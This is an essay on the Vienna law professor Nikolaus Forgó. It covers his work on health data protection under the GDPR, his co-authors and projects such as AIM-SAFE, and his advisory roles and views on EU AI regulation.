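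Forgó starts from a conflict between the patient's autonomy and the interest in research. The old directive had not settled it, leaving 28 national laws with 28 readings of the research exemption and even 28 views of what "personal" data are. Neither of the usual solutions, consent and anonymisation, convinces him. On consent, he quotes an online games shop's terms, dated 1 April 2010, under which customers gave the shop an option on their immortal souls. Anonymisation depends on whether anyone could identify the patient by "all the means reasonably likely to be used", and he follows that phrase with a slide containing only a question mark.

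The drafts of the GDPR then on the table differed widely on when researchers could use health data without consent:

| Draft | Conditions for research without consent |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Anonymous data would not be enough; researchers pseudonymise the data and keep the key separately |
| Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Parliament's lead negotiator | National law allows it; the research serves an "exceptionally high" public interest and is impossible otherwise; the supervisory authority approves it in advance |
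| European Parliament | National law allows it; the research serves a "high public interest" and is impossible otherwise |

Forgó objected that the Parliament's version left unclear which research served a high public interest and how to prove that a study was impossible by other means. He argued that researchers would face greater liability and that the 28 member states could again answer these questions differently.

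He was speaking from experience on one side of the conflict, since researchers had hired him to make their projects lawful. That experience shows in his slides, which describe data protection as "a weapon of mass destruction" and include a complaint that everyone has an opinion and blames the lawyer. Others in the field also pressed their case, including biobanks, whose intervention in the drafting Starkbaum and Felt (2019) have studied. The final GDPR dropped the Parliament's general demand for consent but kept the reference to national law. Forgó's warning about fragmentation therefore held up well, and Donnelly and McDonagh found the same defect four years later.

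### Purpose limitation and big data

Consent has to be specific, so, like purpose limitation, it depends on knowing what the data will be used for when they are collected. In big data analysis this is often unknown, because analysts search large collections for patterns that nobody thought of in advance. Some legal scholars have concluded that purpose limitation will have to be abandoned.

Forgó, Stefanie Hänold and Benjamin Schütze took a more moderate line in "The Principle of Purpose Limitation and Big Data", a chapter that the University of Vienna dates to 2017, and looked for ways to reconcile big data analysis with purpose limitation. A hospital cannot just say that it collects data "for big data analytics", because that is too vague to count as a specified purpose. To judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, Article 6 of the GDPR requires the organisation to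 consider how closely the two are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, what the reuse could mean for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. A hospital that reuses old scans to improve its own treatment planning has a much better case than one that sells them to an insurer.

This leaves a lot to judgment, which is awkward for a company that wants certainty before it invests. It also keeps some protection for patients, who would otherwise have no idea where their records might end up. In *Updating purpose limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) have since extended the debate to AI systems, most of which depend on large amounts of data.

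### Should companies pay people for their health data?

The rules on reuse do not settle who should profit from health data. Companies already do, while the people the data come from usually receive nothing. Baddeley (2018) reports in *Uber and our body* on a proposal by the digital medicine researcher Telenti and colleagues to change this by letting the "owner" share or sell de-identified data. Someone might rent an MRI scan to a company for research, or trade health data for a lower insurance premium, much as an Uber driver earns money from a car.

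Payment can be defended on practical grounds as well as on grounds of fairness. In *Ethics of Buying DNA*, Koplin, Skeggs and Gyngell (2022) say that companies could build better genomic databases by paying people, but they also raise several worries, including exploitation and the possibility that money tempts people into a bad decision. *Ownership of individual-level health data, data sharing, and data governance* reports that supporters of private ownership expect a market to bring researchers and data together, but argues that the market would serve some people badly. For example, data from patients with rare diseases may bring in too little income for a company to collect it from around the world, and research institutes would face new charges.

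In a comment in *Nature Medicine* in October 2022, Forgó and Barbara Prainsack, a political scientist at the University of Vienna, argued against paying people for their health data. According to the university's summary, *Why paying individual people for their health data is a bad idea*, they accept that payment may look fair at first glance but argue that it would increase inequality and make privacy a service for the wealthy. People who cannot pay their rent have a strong reason to sell their data, while rich people can afford to refuse. Similarly, an insurance discount for people who share their data is a surcharge for everyone who does not. Forgó and Prainsack would rather tax companies, including through special data taxes, to return some of the profits to people and communities.

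Their argument is strongest when the payments are large enough to sway poor people. If a record earns only a few euros, there is little pressure to sell, but payment also does little for fairness. But the tax depends on governments to collect the money and spend it well, and a patient whose data proved valuable may never notice the benefit. *Policy Preferences Regarding Health Data Sharing Among Patients With Cancer* describes discussions in which patients ranked payment low overall. Some found the idea of a price on their data "icky", though one participant asked why patients should get nothing when companies earn so much.

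The word "owner" is also a problem in European law. The MyHealthAvatar report had already raised the question of whether an X-ray of a broken bone belongs to the hospital or to the patient. Forgó and his co-authors answered that personal data have no single owner, because many people can use the same data at once, unlike a hammer. Instead of ownership, the law gives patients rights to see, correct and delete the data others hold about them. Patients may also withdraw their consent at any time, so a company that buys data on the basis of consent cannot be sure of keeping the right to use them.

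Prainsack and Forgó's alternative is part of a wider idea called data solidarity, which they set out with El-Sayed, Szoszkiewicz and Baumer (Prainsack, El-Sayed et al., 2022). They start from the unequal distribution of the benefits of digital data and argue that societies are collectively responsible for making digital practices improve everyone's life and for preventing harm more effectively.

The EU has since chosen a system of public permits. The European Health Data Space Regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, and most of its rules on secondary use apply from March 2029. A researcher or company will apply to a public body for a data permit and work with the data in a secure computing environment. Patients can opt out, but nobody has to ask for their consent first. As Spajić explains in *Transforming the secondary use of patient data*, this moves the focus from national to EU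 law, which is roughly what Forgó had found missing in 2014. Kisborsó (2026) welcomes the common catalogue of datasets but sees uncertainty over what the law requires, who is liable and whether companies will keep investing in data.

### The co-authors

Forgó wrote his medical papers with a fairly stable group of co-authors. Marc Stauch worked with him on CHIC, on MyHealthAvatar and on a 2016 article about "patient avatars" and data sharing. Hänold and Iheanyi Nwankwo helped with the Donor's Support Tool and, also in 2017, wrote with Forgó and Kobeissi on the use of tissue and data after a patient's death. His most frequent medical partner is Norbert Graf, a children's cancer specialist at Saarland University. Graf was CHIC's assistant clinical coordinator, co-wrote the paper on the Donor's Support Tool and reviewed the MyHealthAvatar report.

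It is hard to tell who did what. The version history of the MyHealthAvatar report is a small clue. It lists Forgó for the first and final drafts but only Jensen, Dahi and Lishchuk for one in between, which would fit a professor who set the direction and left some of the detailed drafting to his staff.

His books on general data protection law have different co-authors and a different audience, mainly practising lawyers. In 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR, he and Lukas Feiler, a lawyer in Vienna, published a 420-page German commentary on it. A commentary explains a law article by article, so lawyers needed one before the rules took effect in 2018. Feiler, Forgó and Weigl published a 333-page English commentary that year. Forgó also edited *Betrieblicher Datenschutz*, a handbook on company data protection, with Marcus Helfrich and Jochen Schneider. Its second edition, published in 2017,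 has 1,331 pages.

Forgó, Marcelo Corrales and Mark Fenwick edited *New Technology, Big Data and the Law* (2017), which contains the chapter on purpose limitation, and *Robotics, AI and the Future of Law* (2018). They also wrote the introductory chapter of each book, the later one with Ugo Pagallo. In 2022 they returned to the subject of medicine with *AI in eHealth*, which they edited with Michael Wilson and Till Bärnighausen.

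Forgó's work with Brigitta Zöchling-Jud, a professor of civil law in Vienna, was the furthest from data protection. In 2018 they edited an expert report for the Austrian Juristentag, a national conference of lawyers, on whether the contract law in Austria's civil code, which dates from 1811, still works in the digital age. The University of Vienna credits them with the introduction and the summary theses, 54 pages in all.

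The order of names in that list is a poor guide to who led a project. Forgó comes before Corrales and Fenwick as editor of the robotics book, but after them in the entry for one of its chapters.

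## Vienna since 2017: the department, advisory posts and public statements on AI

Forgó's own title also dropped the words "legal informatics" when he moved. In October 2017 he became professor of "Technologie- und Immaterialgüterrecht" (technology and intellectual property law), according to the University of Vienna's invitation to his inaugural lecture, *Einladung zur Antrittsvorlesung* (2018). His English curriculum vitae has "IT- and IP Law", which is narrower, since technology law can also cover drones or genetic tests. But the invitation's list of his research interests begins with "the law of digitalisation and the digitalisation of law", which expresses the two senses of Rechtsinformatik (legal informatics) in newer words.

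Forgó gave his inaugural lecture on 7 June 2018 jointly with Barbara Prainsack, who had worked at King's College London until 2017 and was now professor of comparative policy analysis in Vienna. New professors usually give this lecture alone. They called it "An (und in) der Zukunft arbeiten: Gesellschaftsordnungen im Zeitalter der Digitalisierung". The English title in the University of Vienna's *Inaugural lecture of Univ.-Prof. Nikolaus Forgó and Univ.-Prof. Barbara Prainsack* (2018) is "Working on (and in) the Future: Societies in the Age of Digitalisation". "Gesellschaftsordnungen" is more exact than "societies" because it means the ways in which societies are ordered, which both law and politics deal with.

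The deans of both faculties spoke first, including Ulrike Felt for the social sciences. A year later, Felt and Starkbaum published their study of the biobanks' lobbying. Prainsack had worked on the regulation of DNA technologies and sat on Austria's bioethics commission, so she knew the problems of Forgó's medical projects from the political side. Her article with Forgó against paying people for health data appeared in 2022.

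### The department and its professors

The University of Vienna founded the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law in the year Forgó arrived. In the university's *Welcome to the Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law*, the department's members describe it as a link between the law faculty and the digital revolution. Forgó and Holzweber describe it similarly in their history of legal informatics.

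The department's core subjects are IT and intellectual property law, especially data protection and copyright. It also covers online trade, consumer protection and the regulation of new technologies such as self-driving cars, drones and robots. It also works on "legal tech", software that does part of a lawyer's work. Legal tech includes much of what Reisinger meant by legal informatics in the 1970s.

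Forgó shares the department with two other professors, the public lawyer Iris Eisenberger and Christiane Wendehorst. Wendehorst, professor of civil law in Vienna since 2008, joined the faculty long before the department existed. According to the IDSF conference speaker profile *Christiane Wendehorst*, she was president of the European Law Institute from 2017 to 2021 and co-chaired the German government's Data Ethics Commission in 2018 and 2019.

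The same profile lists Wendehorst as "Co-Head" of the department. It includes posts she took up in 2022, so the title is not left over from the department's founding. Forgó's own biographies describe him as just "head", as did a University of Vienna profile in October 2026. In Hannover, "head" was probably short for "co-head", and the same may be true here. Alternatively, Wendehorst may be his deputy, and "Co-Head" a generous translation of her title. Forgó almost certainly still heads the department, but he may not do so alone.

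### Projects: AI agents and very rare cancers

Outside funding pays for much of the department's research, as it did at the IRI. In 2025 the University of Vienna listed 25 current and 12 completed projects on Forgó's page. One completed project is a single legal opinion on Article 11 of the EU's proposed e-Privacy Regulation, while others are large research consortia.

AIM-SAFE ("A Multi-Agent Framework for Safe, Specialised, and Adaptive Clinical Reasoning") runs from 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2030, according to the University of Vienna's research database. A multi-agent framework divides a task among several AI programs. In a hospital, for example, one program might read a scan, another check the patient's medicines, and a third use both results to propose a treatment.

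Forgó has two researchers on the project, Korenjak Lalovic and Sabra. The database doesn't describe their work, but the project's design suggests which legal questions they will face. Developers need patient records to build and test the agents, which raises the same questions about consent and secondary use as CHIC did. They must also follow the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses. The Act treats medical software that needs outside certification as high-risk, so developers must manage its risks, make it keep logs and design it so that a human can oversee it.

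These duties are harder to meet when a system has several agents. If the third agent proposes a wrong dose because the first misread the scan, the logs have to show where the error began, and a doctor has to notice it in time. The word "adaptive" in the title raises another problem, because a system that keeps changing may no longer be the one the certifiers examined. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change unless the developer planned for that change in the original assessment.

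The database lists Forgó as AIM-SAFE's "project lead", but this probably means he leads Vienna's part. He has the same title for Partner4VRT, an observational study of two very rare cancers in children and young people, and a law professor would be unlikely to run such a study. Partner4VRT started in January 2026 and ends in December 2027. The rarity of the diseases creates a legal difficulty. No single hospital sees enough patients, so hospitals have to share records across borders, and pseudonymisation does little to protect a child who is the country's only such case that year.

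A smaller project concerns "femtech", apps and devices for women's health such as period trackers. Klaudia Kwiatkowska has a 24-month doctoral grant from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, running until September 2027, to study how femtech data is used and misused. Forgó is again the project lead.

### Ars Boni and the teaching prizes

Forgó also hosts a podcast, Ars Boni, which the department's website introduced as "Corona and the Law". The name comes from the Roman jurist Celsus, who defined law as "ars boni et aequi", the art of the good and the fair. The department has a second podcast called Ars Aequi.

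Ars Boni continued after the pandemic and passed 600 episodes in January 2026. In episode 595, dated 7 January, Forgó talked to two guests about legal method and legal tech. Episode 609, on Europe's digital dependence, is dated 17 January. The series has averaged about two episodes a week over the roughly six years since the pandemic began. Fourteen in ten days would be much faster, so the database may not list episodes strictly in order of publication.

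Students can also take part in moot courts, in which they argue an invented case before judges. The department has one for media law and another for data protection, as well as an Art Law Clinic.

Forgó received the Ars Docendi, Austria's state prize for excellent teaching, on 21 September 2023. On 28 June 2024 he, Eisenberger and A. Hofer received the University of Vienna's teaching award. The university's database does not include the juries' reasons, so it is unclear whether the podcast contributed to either award.

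### Three advisory posts

Forgó's curriculum vitae lists three public advisory bodies as current memberships. None of them can make binding decisions.

| Body | Member since | Whom it advises | Still a member in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Council | July 2018 | Austria's federal government | Very probably |
| AI Advisory Board | December 2023 | Austria's federal government and the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator | Yes |
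| Digitalisation Council | March 2017 | Lower Saxony's state government | Probably not |

Forgó is one of two data protection experts on Austria's Data Protection Council, which comments on policy and draft laws. The council is separate from the Data Protection Authority, which handles complaints and can fine companies. Under the rules in Jusline's *Art. 2 § 15 DSG Zusammensetzung*, politicians have the most seats, with the parties sending twelve members in proportion to their strength in parliament's main committee. Eight more come from the chambers of labour and commerce, the states, the municipalities and the federal government. The council itself then chooses the two experts. The work is unpaid.

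The entry "since July 2018" in Forgó's curriculum vitae covers several terms on the Data Protection Council, because an expert member's term ends, at the latest, when a new parliament elects its main committee. The council chose him again after the early election of 2019, according to the University of Vienna's *Renewed appointment as expert member of the Data Protection Council*. That term ended after the election of September 2024. The profile from October 2026 still lists him as a member, so the council has very probably chosen him a third time.

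The AI Advisory Board is newer than the council and has fewer politicians. Florian Tursky, then state secretary for digitalisation, appointed the privacy researcher Walter Peissl to it, and the government presented the board on 12 December 2023, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Walter Peissl member of Austria's first Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board* (2023). Parliament approved the legislation seven weeks later, on 31 January 2024, according to Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence. From a Human Perspective*, a government web page. The law took effect retroactively from 1 January.

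According to Jusline's *§ 20c KOG Künstliche Intelligenz*, the chancellor appoints three of the board's eleven members and the finance minister eight, all for four years. They receive only their expenses. They inform ministers and the regulator about developments in AI, help them set priorities and advise on the national AI strategy. They can also adopt recommendations, which do not bind the government. Horst Bischof of Graz University of Technology chairs the board.

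The four-year terms should last until about the end of 2027, and the board still appears to be active. The *AI Agenda Austria* of FORWIT, the government's advisory council on science, innovation and technology, describes a working group that coordinates closely with the board until 31 December 2026.

Of Forgó's advisory posts, the one on Lower Saxony's digital council (Digitalrat) is doubtful. The state's premier, Stephan Weil, chaired the council, which was supposed to meet three times a year, according to the University of Göttingen. The state's *Mitglieder des Digitalrates* (2018) lists Forgó among 20 members on 10 April 2018, but still under his Hannover institute, which he had left half a year earlier. A later list from the state's economics ministry (Niedersächsisches Wirtschaftsministerium) names Iris Phan of Leibniz Universität Hannover as the expert on IT law and data protection.

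A speaker profile at TU Wien also lists the Lower Saxony post as current, but its wording follows the curriculum vitae so closely that it is not independent evidence. The profile from October 2026 lists only the two Austrian bodies, so Forgó has probably left the council and his curriculum vitae is out of date on this point.

### Digital democracy and too many laws

Forgó set out his views on digital policy in a podcast with Anke Obendiek, a University of Vienna researcher who studies how Europe can become more digitally independent. The university's *Transkript des Audimax Podcasts mit Anke Obendiek und Nikolaus Forgó* is undated, but Forgó mentions unrest over Covid measures in China as current news, so they probably recorded the episode around the end of November 2022.

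The two disagreed about what the internet has done for democracy. Obendiek said that people had expected it to spread democracy almost automatically, and that this had not happened. Instead, large companies had gained market power, and authoritarian tendencies had perhaps grown stronger in some countries. Forgó did not share this "negative mainstream" view and thought the internet had already done a great deal to emancipate people. He agreed that a few platforms had become too dominant, but believed people could reverse this with new ideas and more commitment.

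He was gloomier about surveillance. When the presenter asked which data matter most for a democracy, he said the data nobody collects. He then corrected himself, saying that the aim should be to avoid building profiles of people, not to avoid all data processing, and that nobody should therefore store the data in a form linked to a person.

Obendiek had just pointed out that the more data a company has, the more easily it can trace seemingly impersonal data back to somebody. Forgó knew the problem, since he had doubted in 2014 that anonymisation would work. His first answer, not collecting the data at all, is therefore safer, but it would also rule out much of the medical research he works on.

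Forgó's main complaint about EU law was that there was too much of it and that the parts did not fit together. He listed nine laws and proposals, including the GDPR, the AI Act, the Data Act and the European Health Data Space. He said that even people who work on them full-time, like him, struggled to understand how they relate to each other. Legislators quickly write that a new rule applies subject to the GDPR, he added, but this is very hard to put into practice.

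For example, the AI Act requires developers of a hospital's AI system to use data that represent the patients well, which favours collecting more, while the GDPR limits them to the data they need. Both rules are reasonable, but somebody in the hospital has to decide how many records are enough.

Obendiek was more favourable. She thought the EU was right to start with data and to act against "gatekeepers", the platforms that decide who can reach a market, and gave the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act as examples. She also praised the proposed Data Act for addressing access to data that companies collect but do not use, such as data from cars. The two positions are compatible, because each law may be useful even if nobody can keep track of them all. Obendiek is more convincing on the purpose of the laws, and Forgó on what it takes to follow them. He has also helped lawyers follow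 them by co-editing a commentary on the AI Act with Ceyhun Necati Pehlivan and Peggy Valcke in 2024.

### Military AI, policing and a strategy for Austria

Forgó described a worrying scenario in which an American AI and a Chinese AI negotiate over the use of nuclear weapons in a conflict about Taiwan. He wanted Europe to have some kind of answer, but the very long draft of the AI Act excluded military uses in its second article. He commented, roughly, that you can do it that way, but you don't have to.

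The final AI Act kept the exclusion. The EU justifies it mainly by citing its treaties, which leave national security to the member states and treat defence under separate rules. Obendiek shared Forgó's worry and wanted the EU to do more on security, because otherwise Germany, France and Estonia would each decide for themselves. But a law modelled on product safety would be a poor tool for controlling nuclear weapons, so Forgó's example is more convincing as a case for a European defence policy on AI than as a criticism of the draft.

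The AI Act covers policing, but not defence. Forgó wrote about policing and AI regulation in a six-page article in a German criminology journal in 2023, "Zur Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz, auch in der Strafverfolgung" (on the regulation of AI, including in law enforcement).

In the podcast he also said that Austria's government had abolished the post of digital minister for no visible reason and replaced it with a state secretary in the finance ministry whose strategy was unclear. He objected to the habit of blaming Brussels for unpleasant rules while taking credit at home for popular ones. The state secretary at the time was Tursky, who a year later helped set up the AI Advisory Board, which included Forgó.

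Forgó repeatedly raised the need for a strategy. In 2023 he wrote a paper with Hutter and Serentschy on how Austria could make its digital policy coherent ("aus einem Guss"). In autumn 2024 the AI Advisory Board and FORWIT jointly asked the next government to completely revise the national AI strategy. They wanted the revised strategy to prioritise the use of AI, especially in small and medium-sized companies, but also to consider electricity demand and the effects on society. Forgó's contribution to the text is unknown.

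### Risk, benefit and Europe's place in AI

Forgó and Prainsack made a different criticism of the AI Act in their 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, "New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk without assessing public benefit". The Act sorts systems mainly by the harm they could do, so a diagnostic tool that could save many lives has to meet stricter conditions than a harmless app that helps nobody.

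The Austrian government sees the law more positively. Digital Austria calls it an important milestone for using the advantages of AI and minimising the risks, and a possible model for other countries. In FORWIT's *AI*, published with the joint recommendations, Thomas Henzinger of FORWIT instead asks for member states to apply the law uniformly and "without excessive restrictions". A test of public benefit could easily become one more restriction. It would also be hard to carry out, because officials would have to estimate a product's benefit before it was widely used. But a law that considers only harm gives companies no reason to build what patients need most.

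Journalists still ask Forgó about many subjects. In May 2026 he talked to F. Burstein about digital law, online hatred and AI in the podcast episode "Engagiertes Scheitern" (committed failure), and commented on the election of the head of Austria's public broadcaster. In June he commented on AI in medicine. On 7 December he is due to take part in a lecture on high-risk AI and fundamental rights with Reichel from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

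Forgó's bluntest recent statement is that, in the AI race, "we" in Europe "simply don't play in the top league". Kronen Zeitung used it as the headline of *Forgó* (2026), published on 28 June to accompany an episode of the podcast "Wiener Wissen". In its introduction, the newspaper adds that Europe lags far behind.

Five weeks later, the Austrian AI researcher Sepp Hochreiter was more optimistic in an interview, *KI-Professor Hochreiter* (Ertl, 2026). He said that "we" are among the best in the world in research, but that there is too little capital for larger start-ups and too little money to keep staff. The two men may be talking about different competitions. Hochreiter contradicts Forgó if the competition is in research, but his complaint about money supports Forgó if it is over which companies can afford to build and sell the leading systems.
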